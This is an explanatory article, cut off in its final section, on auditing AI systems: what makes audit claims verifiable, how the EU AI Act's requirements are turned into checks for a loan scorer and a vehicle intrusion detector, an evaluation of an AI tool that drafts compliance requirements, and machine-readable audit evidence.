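# Model-based auditing of AI systems: checking security and ethical requirements, and making the results verifiable

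## What an AI audit checks, and what makes its result verifiable

An AI audit is a structured, independent and evidence-based check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. These may come from a law, a technical standard, a company's own policy or an ethical principle. A bank might commission an audit of the software that scores its loan applicants, a city might require audits of the tools that employers use to rank job candidates, and a company that trains large AI models might let outsiders inspect how it guards them against theft. In each case, people who cannot examine the system themselves want to rely on an auditor's findings.

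Auditing is much older than computing. The word comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of accounts given aloud. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament obliged company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Safety audits of workplaces grew out of trade union demands. In social science, an "audit study" is one in which a researcher varies one characteristic of otherwise similar people and observes the results. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. AI auditing has borrowed from all of these traditions, which is one reason people often mean different things by the term.

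### Audits, tests, certificates and advice

Testing is only one part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for audits of the companies with the most capable AI systems, distinguishes between evaluation, verification and audit. An evaluation measures or characterises a property of a system or company. A verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets applicable standards. Running a loan scorer on a thousand old applications and counting its mistakes is therefore an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent person compares the count with a limit set beforehand and reports the result with the evidence.

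Aerospace certification is stricter about audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list three conditions it sets: auditors are external and independent, they follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. AI audits often fall short of these conditions. Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond a single AI model, and 65.5% proposed or conceptualised a method instead of applying an existing one. An earlier survey they cite found that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, and only 3% the full system.

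An audit may lead to a certificate. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) write in *Auditing large language models* that "auditing does not equal certification", because a certificate also needs a predefined standard and an institution that protects the integrity of the process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a procedure that ends with a certificate. The company submits documents, and the auditor judges whether they satisfy the criteria. The auditor then checks whether the documents are true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes a report. The certificate states whether the system passed or failed.

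Advice is harder to separate from auditing. Financial auditors have advised managers on business risks since the 1980s, alongside checking the books, and Mökander describes a lasting tension between the auditor's need to be independent of the company and the fact that audits work best when the two cooperate. In response, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for a mostly retrospective check of outcomes and "assurance" for continuing work with a system's makers that also covers processes and aims at improvement. Other writers count the examination of processes as auditing too, which is more practical because most AI regulation consists of rules about process. But the worry behind the distinction is sound, because an auditor who helps design a safeguard and later reports that it works is checking their own advice.

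### Requirements, and where to check them

Mökander divides the baselines that AI audits check against into technical, legal and ethical. A technical baseline is a specification, such as a maximum error rate or a degree of resistance to manipulated inputs. A legal baseline comes from legislation. In 2020, for example, Silva and colleagues audited Facebook's system for delivering advertisements and found that it broke laws on political advertising. Ethical baselines are voluntary principles that go beyond the law. In 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to judge whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published ethics principles.

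Legal, policy and technical audits overlap in practice. Auditors usually rely on technical evidence to establish legal compliance, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also observes. For example, a requirement that a company protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft can appear in a statute, the company's policy and an engineering specification, and a single attempted break-in can provide evidence about compliance with all three.

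Mökander and colleagues divide audits of large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, into three layers. A governance audit examines the procedures, records and division of responsibility at the company that builds the model. A model audit examines the trained model before release, and they suggest starting with its performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. An application audit examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and how the product affects people, and it continues after launch. Findings pass between layers. Limitations found in a model audit give the application auditor a list of things to look for, and logs from the application go back to the developer.

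An audit of the model alone cannot settle whether an AI system discriminates unjustly, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on context and differs between jurisdictions. The auditor has to judge this in the application that uses the model. A model audit can still expose a root cause, such as training data that reflect past injustice.

### Three meanings of "model"

In the phrase "model audit", the model is the thing being audited. In auditing, "model" can also mean a structured description of a system and its requirements, or an AI model that does the auditing. When Davis and colleagues selected their literature, they kept documents in which AI was the target of the audit and excluded those in which it was only a tool for evaluating something else.

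"Model-based audit" has no settled definition. The descriptive sense goes back at least to *Model-based assurance of security controls* (2007), which proposed modelling the measurable aspects of security controls and using the models to analyse a company's security data. The aim was for software to do some of the work that had depended on people. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) applies a related idea to AI regulation by putting requirements and evidence in a format that software can process.

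Below, "model-based" is used mainly in its descriptive sense. A *system model* is an explicit, structured description of a system's parts, data flows, risks and requirements. In a *model-based audit*, the auditor derives the checks and evidence from a system model. An *AI auditor* is an AI model that tests or assesses another AI system, while "auditor" alone means a person or an organisation.

### A loan scorer, from description to evidence

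Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on personal loans. Applicants fill in a form, and a program turns their answers into numbers. A trained model, the scorer, converts these into a score between 0 and 1,000, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. A loan officer can overrule the result. Every three months the bank retrains the scorer on new data.

To build a system model, the auditor writes down each component and the data that pass between them, and asks what could go wrong at each point. Each risk leads to a requirement. For each requirement the auditor devises a check, which is a concrete test or document review that stands in for the requirement, and the check determines what evidence to collect. A small part of the result might look like this:

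| Component | Risk | Requirement | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past lending decisions favoured men | The bank examines its data for bias before training | Repeat the bank's analysis on a sample | The bank's analysis, the sample, the repeated result |
| Scorer | Inputs such as part-time work act as substitutes for sex | The scorer does not discriminate by sex | Compare approval rates for men and women on last year's applications | Test data, code, scorer version, both rates |
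| Cut-off | A manager moves it without review | Two people approve every change | Trace each change to two signatures | Change log, approvals |
| Stored scorer file | An intruder swaps the file | Only authorised staff can replace it | Try to replace it from an ordinary staff account | Record of the attempt, access list |
| Loan officer | Officers overrule the scorer more often to the disadvantage of women | Final decisions do not discriminate by sex | Compare overrides for men and women | Decision log |

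The table lists both ethical and security requirements, and an auditor can treat them the same way. It also shows which components have no check. When the bank replaces a component, the auditor can see from the table which checks to repeat.

The method is only as good as the description, though. If the auditor never learns that loan officers can overrule the scorer, no check will cover their decisions, and even a faultless audit of the other four rows will miss any discrimination those decisions add. Specialists also miss things. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and then put them to practitioners. The final list has a 44th, which concerns external components and the supply chain. For the bank, that would mean, say, a credit history bought from another firm.

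### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access to the system determines which of these checks are possible. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. This is enough to test the scorer with pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit almost always requires at least this much access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the raw score behind each loan approval. Those scores might show that approved women pass by a narrower margin than approved men. White-box access exposes all the internals, including the weights, so the auditor can calculate how each input affects the score or search for weaknesses automatically.

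*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues, however, count training data as part of white-box access. Because the labels are used differently, a reader of an audit report needs a list of what the auditor saw.

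Whether black-box access is enough is disputed, and companies have an interest in the answer. Google, lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that there are too many possible inputs to cover, that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that developers who know the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases. They propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to address the objection that deep access invites leaks, including letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it.

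The argument is strongest for systems that accept free text. A loan scorer with twenty inputs is much easier to test, and an auditor with unlimited queries could learn a great deal about it. But queries alone will not reveal where the training data came from or who can change the cut-off.

### Six conditions for a verifiable claim

An audit claim is a statement that a named system meets a named requirement, with the evidence for it. "This loan scorer does not discriminate by sex" sounds like one. Before anybody can verify it, six conditions have to hold:

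- Interpretation: the checks represent the requirement.
- Measurement: the test measures what the check names.
- Execution: the auditor or the company ran the test and reported it as described.
- Identity: the result belongs to a specified model and configuration.
- Deployment: users get that version.
- Currency: the result still holds.

An auditor can misinterpret a requirement before any testing starts, because "discriminate" has more than one legal meaning. Treating a woman worse because she is a woman is disparate treatment. A neutral-looking rule that harms women more than men can amount to disparate impact. American credit regulation long covered both; *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law centre NCLC, traces the regulation's "effects test" for disparate impact to 1977. On April 22, 2026, the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection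 Bureau (CFPB), published a rule removing that test, effective July 21. The bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not itself permit effects-based tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, which also quotes a former CFPB official who thinks the courts may well reject the rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the bureau.

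Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, however, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The same scorer can therefore face one federal test when the bank uses it for personal loans and another when the bank uses it for mortgages.

If the bank accepts that effects matter, it still has to choose how to measure them, and reasonable measures can conflict. For example, if 800 of 1,000 male applicants and 700 of 1,000 female applicants would repay, a perfectly accurate scorer approves exactly those 1,500 people. It passes a check on wrongful refusals because it refuses no one who would repay, but it fails a check for equal approval rates because it approves 80% of the men and 70% of the women. To bring both rates to 75%, the bank would have to turn away 50 men who would repay and lend to 50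 women who would not. Mökander and colleagues regard the choice between such definitions of fairness as political. An auditor can state which definition the check uses, but has no technical ground for calling it the only right one.

Measurement concerns whether the test captures the quantity that the check names. Suppose the check is for equal approval rates between men and women, and the true rate is 60% for both. If the auditor tests 100 of each, chance alone will produce a gap of anywhere up to about 14 percentage points in 95% of tests. With 10,000 of each, the figure falls to about 1.4 points. A small test can therefore make a fair scorer look biased or hide a real bias. This is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats audit evidence as a problem in hypothesis testing, in which the auditor has to state the assumptions needed to interpret the result.

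Some faults in a test remain however much data it uses. A bank that does not record applicants' sex may guess it from first names, and the test then compares guessed groups. A check on wrongful refusals has a worse problem, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. These are problems of construct validity, the extent to which a metric measures what it is supposed to.

Execution fails when the report does not match what happened. The bank's staff might run the test on five samples and report only the most favorable result, or drop incomplete applications that came mostly from part-time workers. Outsiders can seldom tell, because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Auditors can guard against this by choosing the sample and running the test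 themselves, or at least by watching staff rerun it.

"This loan scorer" is also an imprecise description, because the bank retrains the scorer four times a year. A test result applies only to a particular set of weights, input-preparation program and cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 600 to 650 can widen the gap between men and women even if the weights stay the same. To meet the identity condition, the auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. A bank that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the data without revealing them.

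A correctly identified scorer may still not be the one the bank uses on its customers. The bank could dishonestly submit a careful version for audit and run a more profitable one, or it could forget that its phone app still uses last year's version. The deployment condition therefore requires evidence from the live system, such as a fingerprint taken on the server that handles real applications, or test applications submitted by the same route as real ones. Brundage and colleagues, in listing the access that auditors may need, separate the production versions of a model from versions with fewer safeguards. Versions with fewer safeguards are useful for finding out what a model is capable of, but only the production version can show how it behaves towards its users.

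An audit result must also be current. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For the loan scorer, an obvious end point is the next retraining. The finding can also expire while the scorer stays the same, for instance if the bank starts advertising to younger people and the mix of applicants changes. Mökander and colleagues observed in 2023 that most AI audits examined a system at a single point in time, and they called for continuous monitoring as well. Software can track approval rates every day, but it is poorly suited to assessing whether managers take the results seriously. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine automated monitoring with periodic deep assessments, and with extra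 reviews after a major change or a serious incident.

A claim that meets all six conditions is much narrower than the original, but another person could check every part of it. An example would be "In a test on March 3, version 7 of the scorer, with a cut-off of 620, approved men and women at rates less than two percentage points apart. The test used 20,000 applications from the previous year, half from men and half from women. Version 7 handles all online applications, and this finding no longer applies once the bank retrains it."

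### Documented, reproducible, confirmed or proved

Claims also differ in the support behind them. A claim is documented if the bank holds a record of the test. It is reproducible if someone else using the same scorer, data and code would get the same numbers. It has third-party confirmation if an independent auditor has examined the evidence. These examinations vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade them. The most recent kind of support is cryptographic proof, which shows mathematically that a stated computation, on a model fixed by a commitment, gave the stated result. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this without revealing the model. An alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that provides a signed statement of what it ran.

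Reproducibility, independent auditing and cryptographic proof support different claims about an audit, so they do not form a scale from weaker to stronger. A result can be reproduced exactly even if the test used the wrong version of the system. An independent auditor may have relied on documents that the company selected. A cryptographic proof gives very strong evidence of which system was tested and how the test was run, but not of what the result means. For example, a proof that approval rates matched on 100 applications shows only that they matched on those applications. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a system with policies and thresholds, from validation, which decides whether the overall claim is acceptable given outside criteria and the risks that an organisation will bear. Cryptography can help with verification, but validation still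 requires judgement.

All four kinds of support depend on what the bank has kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, and traces it to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Auditability differs from explainability, since an auditor can check a scorer's approval rates even if nobody understands its inner workings. It is also hard to add afterwards. If the bank never logged which version scored which applicant, an auditor may be unable to reconstruct that record. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits and the verification of model properties among the unsolved technical problems.

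## Turning the EU AI Act into checks: a verification framework tried on a vehicle system

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of those products, and the product needs a third-party assessment, as some medical devices do.

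Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors, applies these definitions to a fictional loan app. The app is high-risk because it scores credit, and the lender is the provider because it built the app for its own use. The bank with the loan scorer is likewise the provider of a high-risk system.

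Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

| Article | Requirement | Example for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable | List the ways a wrong refusal could harm an applicant |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias | Compare past applicants with the people who apply now |
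| 11 | Write technical documentation before release | Describe the scorer, its data and its tests |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Record which version scored which applicant |
| 13 | Give users the information they need to interpret the output | Tell loan officers where the scorer is unreliable |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system and override it | Allow a loan officer to reverse a refusal |
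| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Limit wrong refusals and protect the scorer's file |

### Who assesses the system, and from when

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to establish whether it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The exception is biometric systems, whose provider may do this only if it has applied official standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must carry out the assessment.

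AI in Annex I products generally follows the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, which doesn't always require an outside assessor. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body where the product law gives them that choice. A bank can also lawfully use a credit scorer that no outsider has examined. Its self-assessment may be thorough, but it is not an audit, because nobody independent took part.

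None of these requirements applies yet. The amending law postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. The law's stated reason is that the standards and the national authorities were late. A type of system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change will matter a good deal to the bank.

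The late standards are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a legal presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard comes with an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The annex would give auditors an official way to link the law to more concrete criteria.

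The only harmonised standard in place for the Act so far covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the provider's procedures for design, testing and monitoring. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026 as the first standard written to support the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Standards for the system requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are at various stages. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the European draft on logging had only reached the enquiry stage, when national members comment.

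### Why a certified management system is not a certified AI system

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are sets of policies, responsibilities and review procedures. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify these systems. Neither standard covers the assurance of an individual AI system, and Compact concludes that the two alone cannot provide the assurance that the AI Act requires.

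Suppose the bank's procedure requires a bias test before every release. Its staff run the test, find that the scorer wrongly refuses more women than men, and record the result. An authorized manager accepts the difference, and the bank releases the scorer. An auditor of the management system could find that everyone followed the procedure. But the certificate would not show that the scorer meets any limit on discrimination, or even which version the bank uses.

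Likewise, the new European standard, EN 18286, can support a presumption that the bank's quality management meets Article 17, but it cannot establish that the scorer is accurate enough for Article 15. The Act treats these as separate matters. When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines both the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation.

A management certificate can still be useful evidence that changes need approval or that staff keep logs. An auditor who trusts those procedures may need to recheck fewer records, but still has to test the system.

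### From legal text to named checks

While the standards are unfinished, researchers have proposed their own ways of turning the Act into checks. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) built a framework from eleven groups of requirements. Seven come from the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019: human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. The other four are duties in the Act on quality management, risk management, documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divided each group into smaller requirements, looked for guidance on each in laws, standards, an auditors' manual and the scientific literature, and then named a method for checking each requirement.

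The framework classifies every method by type and by target. The type is either a *control*, which examines procedures and safeguards that should exist before release, or a *test*, which examines how the system behaves. The target is the data, the model, the processes around them, the final product, or some combination of these. For the loan scorer, confirming that the bank tracks versions of its training data would be a control on data and processes. Measuring whether the scorer's confidence matches its accuracy would be a test of the model.

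Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The framework divides this requirement into resilience, robustness to attacks, safe fallback, and accuracy with a measure of uncertainty. Seven methods cover these four parts.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the framework on a system under development with a Swedish car manufacturer. The components of a modern car exchange messages over internal networks, and an attacker who gets into those networks may be able to interfere with the vehicle. The system is an intrusion detector, which uses machine learning and logical rules to find suspicious traffic and shows engineers why it flagged something. For Article 15, the result was as follows:

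| Method | Question for the auditor | Type | Entry for the intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Has anyone exposed the system to extreme loads or unusual cases? | Test | Engineers evaluated baseline models under heavy simulated traffic |
| Drift detection | Does anyone monitor changes in the data? | Test | Watch for changes in traffic, for example after new firmware, and retrain or review the model |
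| Chaos engineering | Has anyone injected faults under realistic conditions? | Test | No entry |
| Fail-over | Do backup components exist? | Control | Revert to simpler rules or human monitoring if the model fails |
| Red teaming | Does anyone attack the system to find weaknesses? | Test | Engineers used synthetic attacks, including manipulated clock-synchronisation messages |
| Human fallback | Can a person take over after a failure? | Control | A person verifies detections in which the system has low confidence |
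| Calibration | Do confidence scores match actual performance? | Test | Performance figures include confidence intervals, and engineers can adjust thresholds |

The framework is more useful than the legal text alone. A developer can see which kinds of evidence to prepare, and an auditor can quickly see that nobody reported a fault-injection exercise. Each item can be traced to an article of the Act or a named source of guidance.

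However, most of the questions ask whether an activity took place, and none sets a result that the system must reach. A detector that missed half of the synthetic attacks would still satisfy the question about red teaming. The framework in general has the same limitation. Only 13 of the 66 methods in its tables are tests, and several of those only confirm that someone else ran a test.

### What the vehicle case could not settle

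The case study gives no verdict on whether the detector complies with the Act. It reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or pass mark. Some entries describe completed work, such as the stress test, while others are instructions for later, such as monitoring drift. An auditor would have to separate the two before relying on either.

A few checks changed meaning when the framework was applied to the vehicle system. Calibration checks whether confidence scores are accurate, so about 90% of alerts raised with 90% confidence should be real attacks. The detector's entry for this check offers confidence intervals around a performance figure, which do not show this, although a separate documentation entry lists calibration curves among the evidence to provide. The framework's fairness check on data looks for gaps in representation. The detector's entry records that the attack data were balanced,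 which helps the system recognise different attacks but has little to do with fairness between people. The framework also calls for affected users and communities to take part in the design, but the entry describes a review by security experts and engineers.

Some of these changes may be sensible, since an intrusion detector is unlikely to treat men and women differently. But an auditor who finds that a requirement doesn't apply should record that and explain why, instead of filling the row with a different activity. Otherwise the table can look complete even where the auditor has misinterpreted a requirement.

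The legal classification is doubtful too. Buscemi and colleagues treat the detector as high-risk and assess it against Articles 9 to 15. But vehicle approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in products covered by that section. According to the amending law, those product laws will in time incorporate corresponding requirements. A car manufacturer can use the framework to prepare for them, but a completed table would not show that the detector meets the final vehicle rules.

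Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that any mapping from law to technical methods involves judgement and that theirs needs adapting to each field. They describe it as a reference to refine over time and warn against using it as a prescriptive checklist.

### Contracts between suppliers and models of power grids

A car manufacturer rarely builds every component itself, so evidence about a system may be spread over several companies. Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS address this problem in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). They began with an international standard that lists the qualities of a good AI product, then added qualities that the Act requires but the standard lacked, including human oversight, fairness and several aspects of data quality. They then mapped each article to some of these qualities. Article 15, for example, corresponds to qualities including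 functional correctness, fault tolerance, robustness and resistance.

The second part of the method divides the work among suppliers through *design contracts*, in which a company guarantees a result if certain assumptions hold. One company's assumptions become technical requirements for another. In an example about explainability, a provider supplies a component that recognises traffic signs. The provider guarantees that suitable documentation will be available, assuming, among other things, that the component can express the factors behind its predictions in a way people understand. Five technical requirements follow, four for the developer of the AI model and one for the company that integrates the component into the car. The developer must, for example, supply a method for explaining individual predictions.

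A contract for the intrusion detector might include the assumption that the network supplier gives notice of every firmware update. If the supplier changes the firmware without notice and the detector begins to miss attacks, the auditor can see which assumption failed and who was responsible for it. The framework of Buscemi and colleagues includes a check for documented responsibilities but does not assign each check to a company.

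The contracts can still be imprecise. For example, the developer's explanation method must satisfy "the required level of explainability", but the example does not define that level. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that there are no precise metrics for qualities such as fairness and transparency, and that this is a particular problem in contracts. They also do not measure how much of each article their mapping covers.

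In model-based systems engineering, engineers keep a connected digital model of a system's components, data flows, requirements and tests, so that someone who changes a component can find the requirements and tests it affects. The term *system model* has a similar meaning in auditing. Electricity companies have used such methods for more than a decade and share a framework for describing power grids.

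*Compliance by Design for Cyber-Physical Energy Systems* (Vereno, Polanec and Neureiter, 2024) examines how far this practice could help AI in power grids meet the Act. The researchers graded its potential for each article from 1 (ancillary) to 4 (fundamental). Technical documentation received the only 4. Risk management and data governance received 3, human oversight and the accuracy requirements 2, and record-keeping and transparency 1. The grades are the researchers' judgement, which they did not test in an audit.

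The pattern is plausible because a model of a grid can show which substations depend on an AI forecast and where an operator can intervene. It could also supply much of the technical documentation. But the model can't show whether the forecast is accurate or whether the operator notices a bad one in time. Vereno and colleagues found no widely accepted way of modelling the AI parts of a system and called for a standard method of assessing compliance from models.

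An auditor could combine the three approaches. The entries for the intrusion detector describe its data flow well, from capturing network messages to sending alerts, but only as one item of documentation. If the auditor wrote that description first, they could look for risks at each step, choose checks from the framework and use contracts to assign responsibility for the evidence. Both the Fraunhofer and the power-grid work relied on the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, so an auditor would have to compare their mappings with the current law before using them.

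### Deriving requirements automatically

Most organisations still do this work by hand. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners. None of the practitioners reported automatic evidence collection, and 40% relied on documented reviews with checklists, tables or wikis. They were interested in AI tools, but 53% preferred an assistant whose work a person must approve. The sample is small and drawn largely from people already interested in the subject, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

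*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open-source tool that uses AI models to turn the Act into requirements for a particular system. An ordinary program first splits the amended Act into articles, paragraphs and points. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, then extracts individual duties, permissions and exemptions from 30 core articles and annexes, and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepts or rejects each one.

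When a user submits a system, the tool reads its documentation but not its code. The first model proposes facts about the system, such as its field of use, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts, and then an ordinary program applies fixed rules to determine the risk level. The model then writes requirements for each relevant article, citing the provisions behind them, and the judge checks the result.

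The researchers ran the tool on a program that ranks job applicants' résumés and on one that analyses medical images, and it produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts rated a random sample of 37 from Articles 9 to 15. A majority gave all 37 a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness and for completeness. A majority also gave 35 high scores for clarity and judged 36 to be specific to the system.

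These results are encouraging, but they give little information about which requirements are better than others. For correctness, 175 of the 184 scores were high. Two experts who gave high scores at random at that rate would agree on whether a requirement deserved one about 91% of the time, and the real experts also agreed 91% of the time. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It was −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness. The experts rated nearly everything highly, and the small differences in their scores did not show agreement about which requirements were weaker.

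The judge model's record has the same problem. On correctness and completeness, its verdicts matched the experts' majority for all 37 requirements, but approving everything would have given the same result. On clarity, its verdicts matched for 31 requirements, while approving everything would have matched for 35. On whether a requirement was specific to the system, they matched for 30 of the 36 that had a majority, while approving everything would have matched for all 36.

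Two omissions matter more for an audit. The experts compared each requirement with the provisions it cited but did not look for provisions the tool had missed, so a high completeness score does not mean that the list of requirements was complete. They also did not open the code, even though five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring program name specific code files. None of the experts took part as a lawyer. One pointed out that some provisions might not apply to these systems, and the tool does not check whether each provision applies. So far, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues have shown that the tool can write a plausible first draft, with references, for a person with legal knowledge to review.

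### Who decides what is "appropriate"

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" express a judgement about which risks people should have to bear, and no procedure can derive that judgement from the text of the law. A checklist may make the problem worse by presenting somebody's opinion as a technical result.

The intrusion detector, for example, might miss 1% of attacks and raise a false alarm every day on one setting, but miss 5% and raise a false alarm once a month on another. Testing can establish these figures and help predict how soon drivers will begin to ignore the alarms. But someone still has to decide how many more missed attacks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the manufacturer, the driver and a pedestrian may disagree.

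The usual reply is that auditors make such judgements anyway, so it is better to write them down. Compact, for example, argues that audit criteria require professional judgement and that auditors should be open about how they choose and apply them. If the manufacturer records that it accepted a 5% miss rate, along with who accepted it and why, a regulator can object to the figure and another auditor can compare it with the figure for a similar car. A statement that the detector's accuracy was "appropriate" gives them little to challenge or compare.

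In one example from the TERE4AI evaluation, the tool classified the medical imaging program as high-risk because the program appeared to sort people by biometric characteristics. Three of the five experts agreed, one thought the Act prohibited the program, and one could not tell. Two commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule behind the classification. The tool did not resolve the question, but it showed the deciding rule and the facts, so the experts could say what they disagreed with.

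The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on whether the record contains the judgement and on who can read that record. The published entries for the intrusion detector leave the judgement out, since they give neither a threshold nor a reason for one. Providers must make their technical documentation available to the authorities, but the Act does not give a refused loan applicant or a car's passenger a general right to see it, which makes it hard for them to learn of the judgement and contest it.

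Harmonised standards will move some of these decisions from individual providers to standards committees. That should make audits easier to compare, especially if a standard sets a numerical limit. It also gives the committees' choices legal weight, because providers who follow the standards gain a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote after a favourable enquiry, with comments from the enquiry deferred to the next version.

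Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained to the EU's ombudsman about how the Commission handled the transparency and inclusiveness of this process. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the standards. If a committee decides how many missed attacks are acceptable, outsiders need to know how it chose that number before they can argue for a different one.

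## Producing audit evidence automatically: a credit scorer and a medical imaging system

Suppose the bank's technical documentation says that the scorer treats men and women alike. An auditor asks for the test supporting this claim, and the compliance department sends a slide with a percentage. Nobody recorded which version of the scorer the developers tested, on which applications, or with what program. The percentage may be right, but the auditor can't verify that it describes the system.

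This problem arises because compliance staff often write their documents separately from the code that trains the model. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* describes auditors who ask for evidence and get documents that are six months old. If a bank retrains its credit scorer every three months, those documents would describe a version it no longer uses. Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, who founded a compliance software company, and three researchers at a Madrid university propose that the training program produce the evidence as it runs.

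### A security format extended to AI

Their proposal extends OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the American standards agency NIST developed for cybersecurity. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, requires it. OSCAL puts requirements and test results into files that software can read. A *catalog* lists requirements (controls), and a *profile* selects the ones that apply to a type of system. A *component definition* describes how part of the system implements them. The *assessment plan* sets out the tests, the *assessment results* record the outcomes, and a *plan of action and milestones* tracks repairs to whatever failed.

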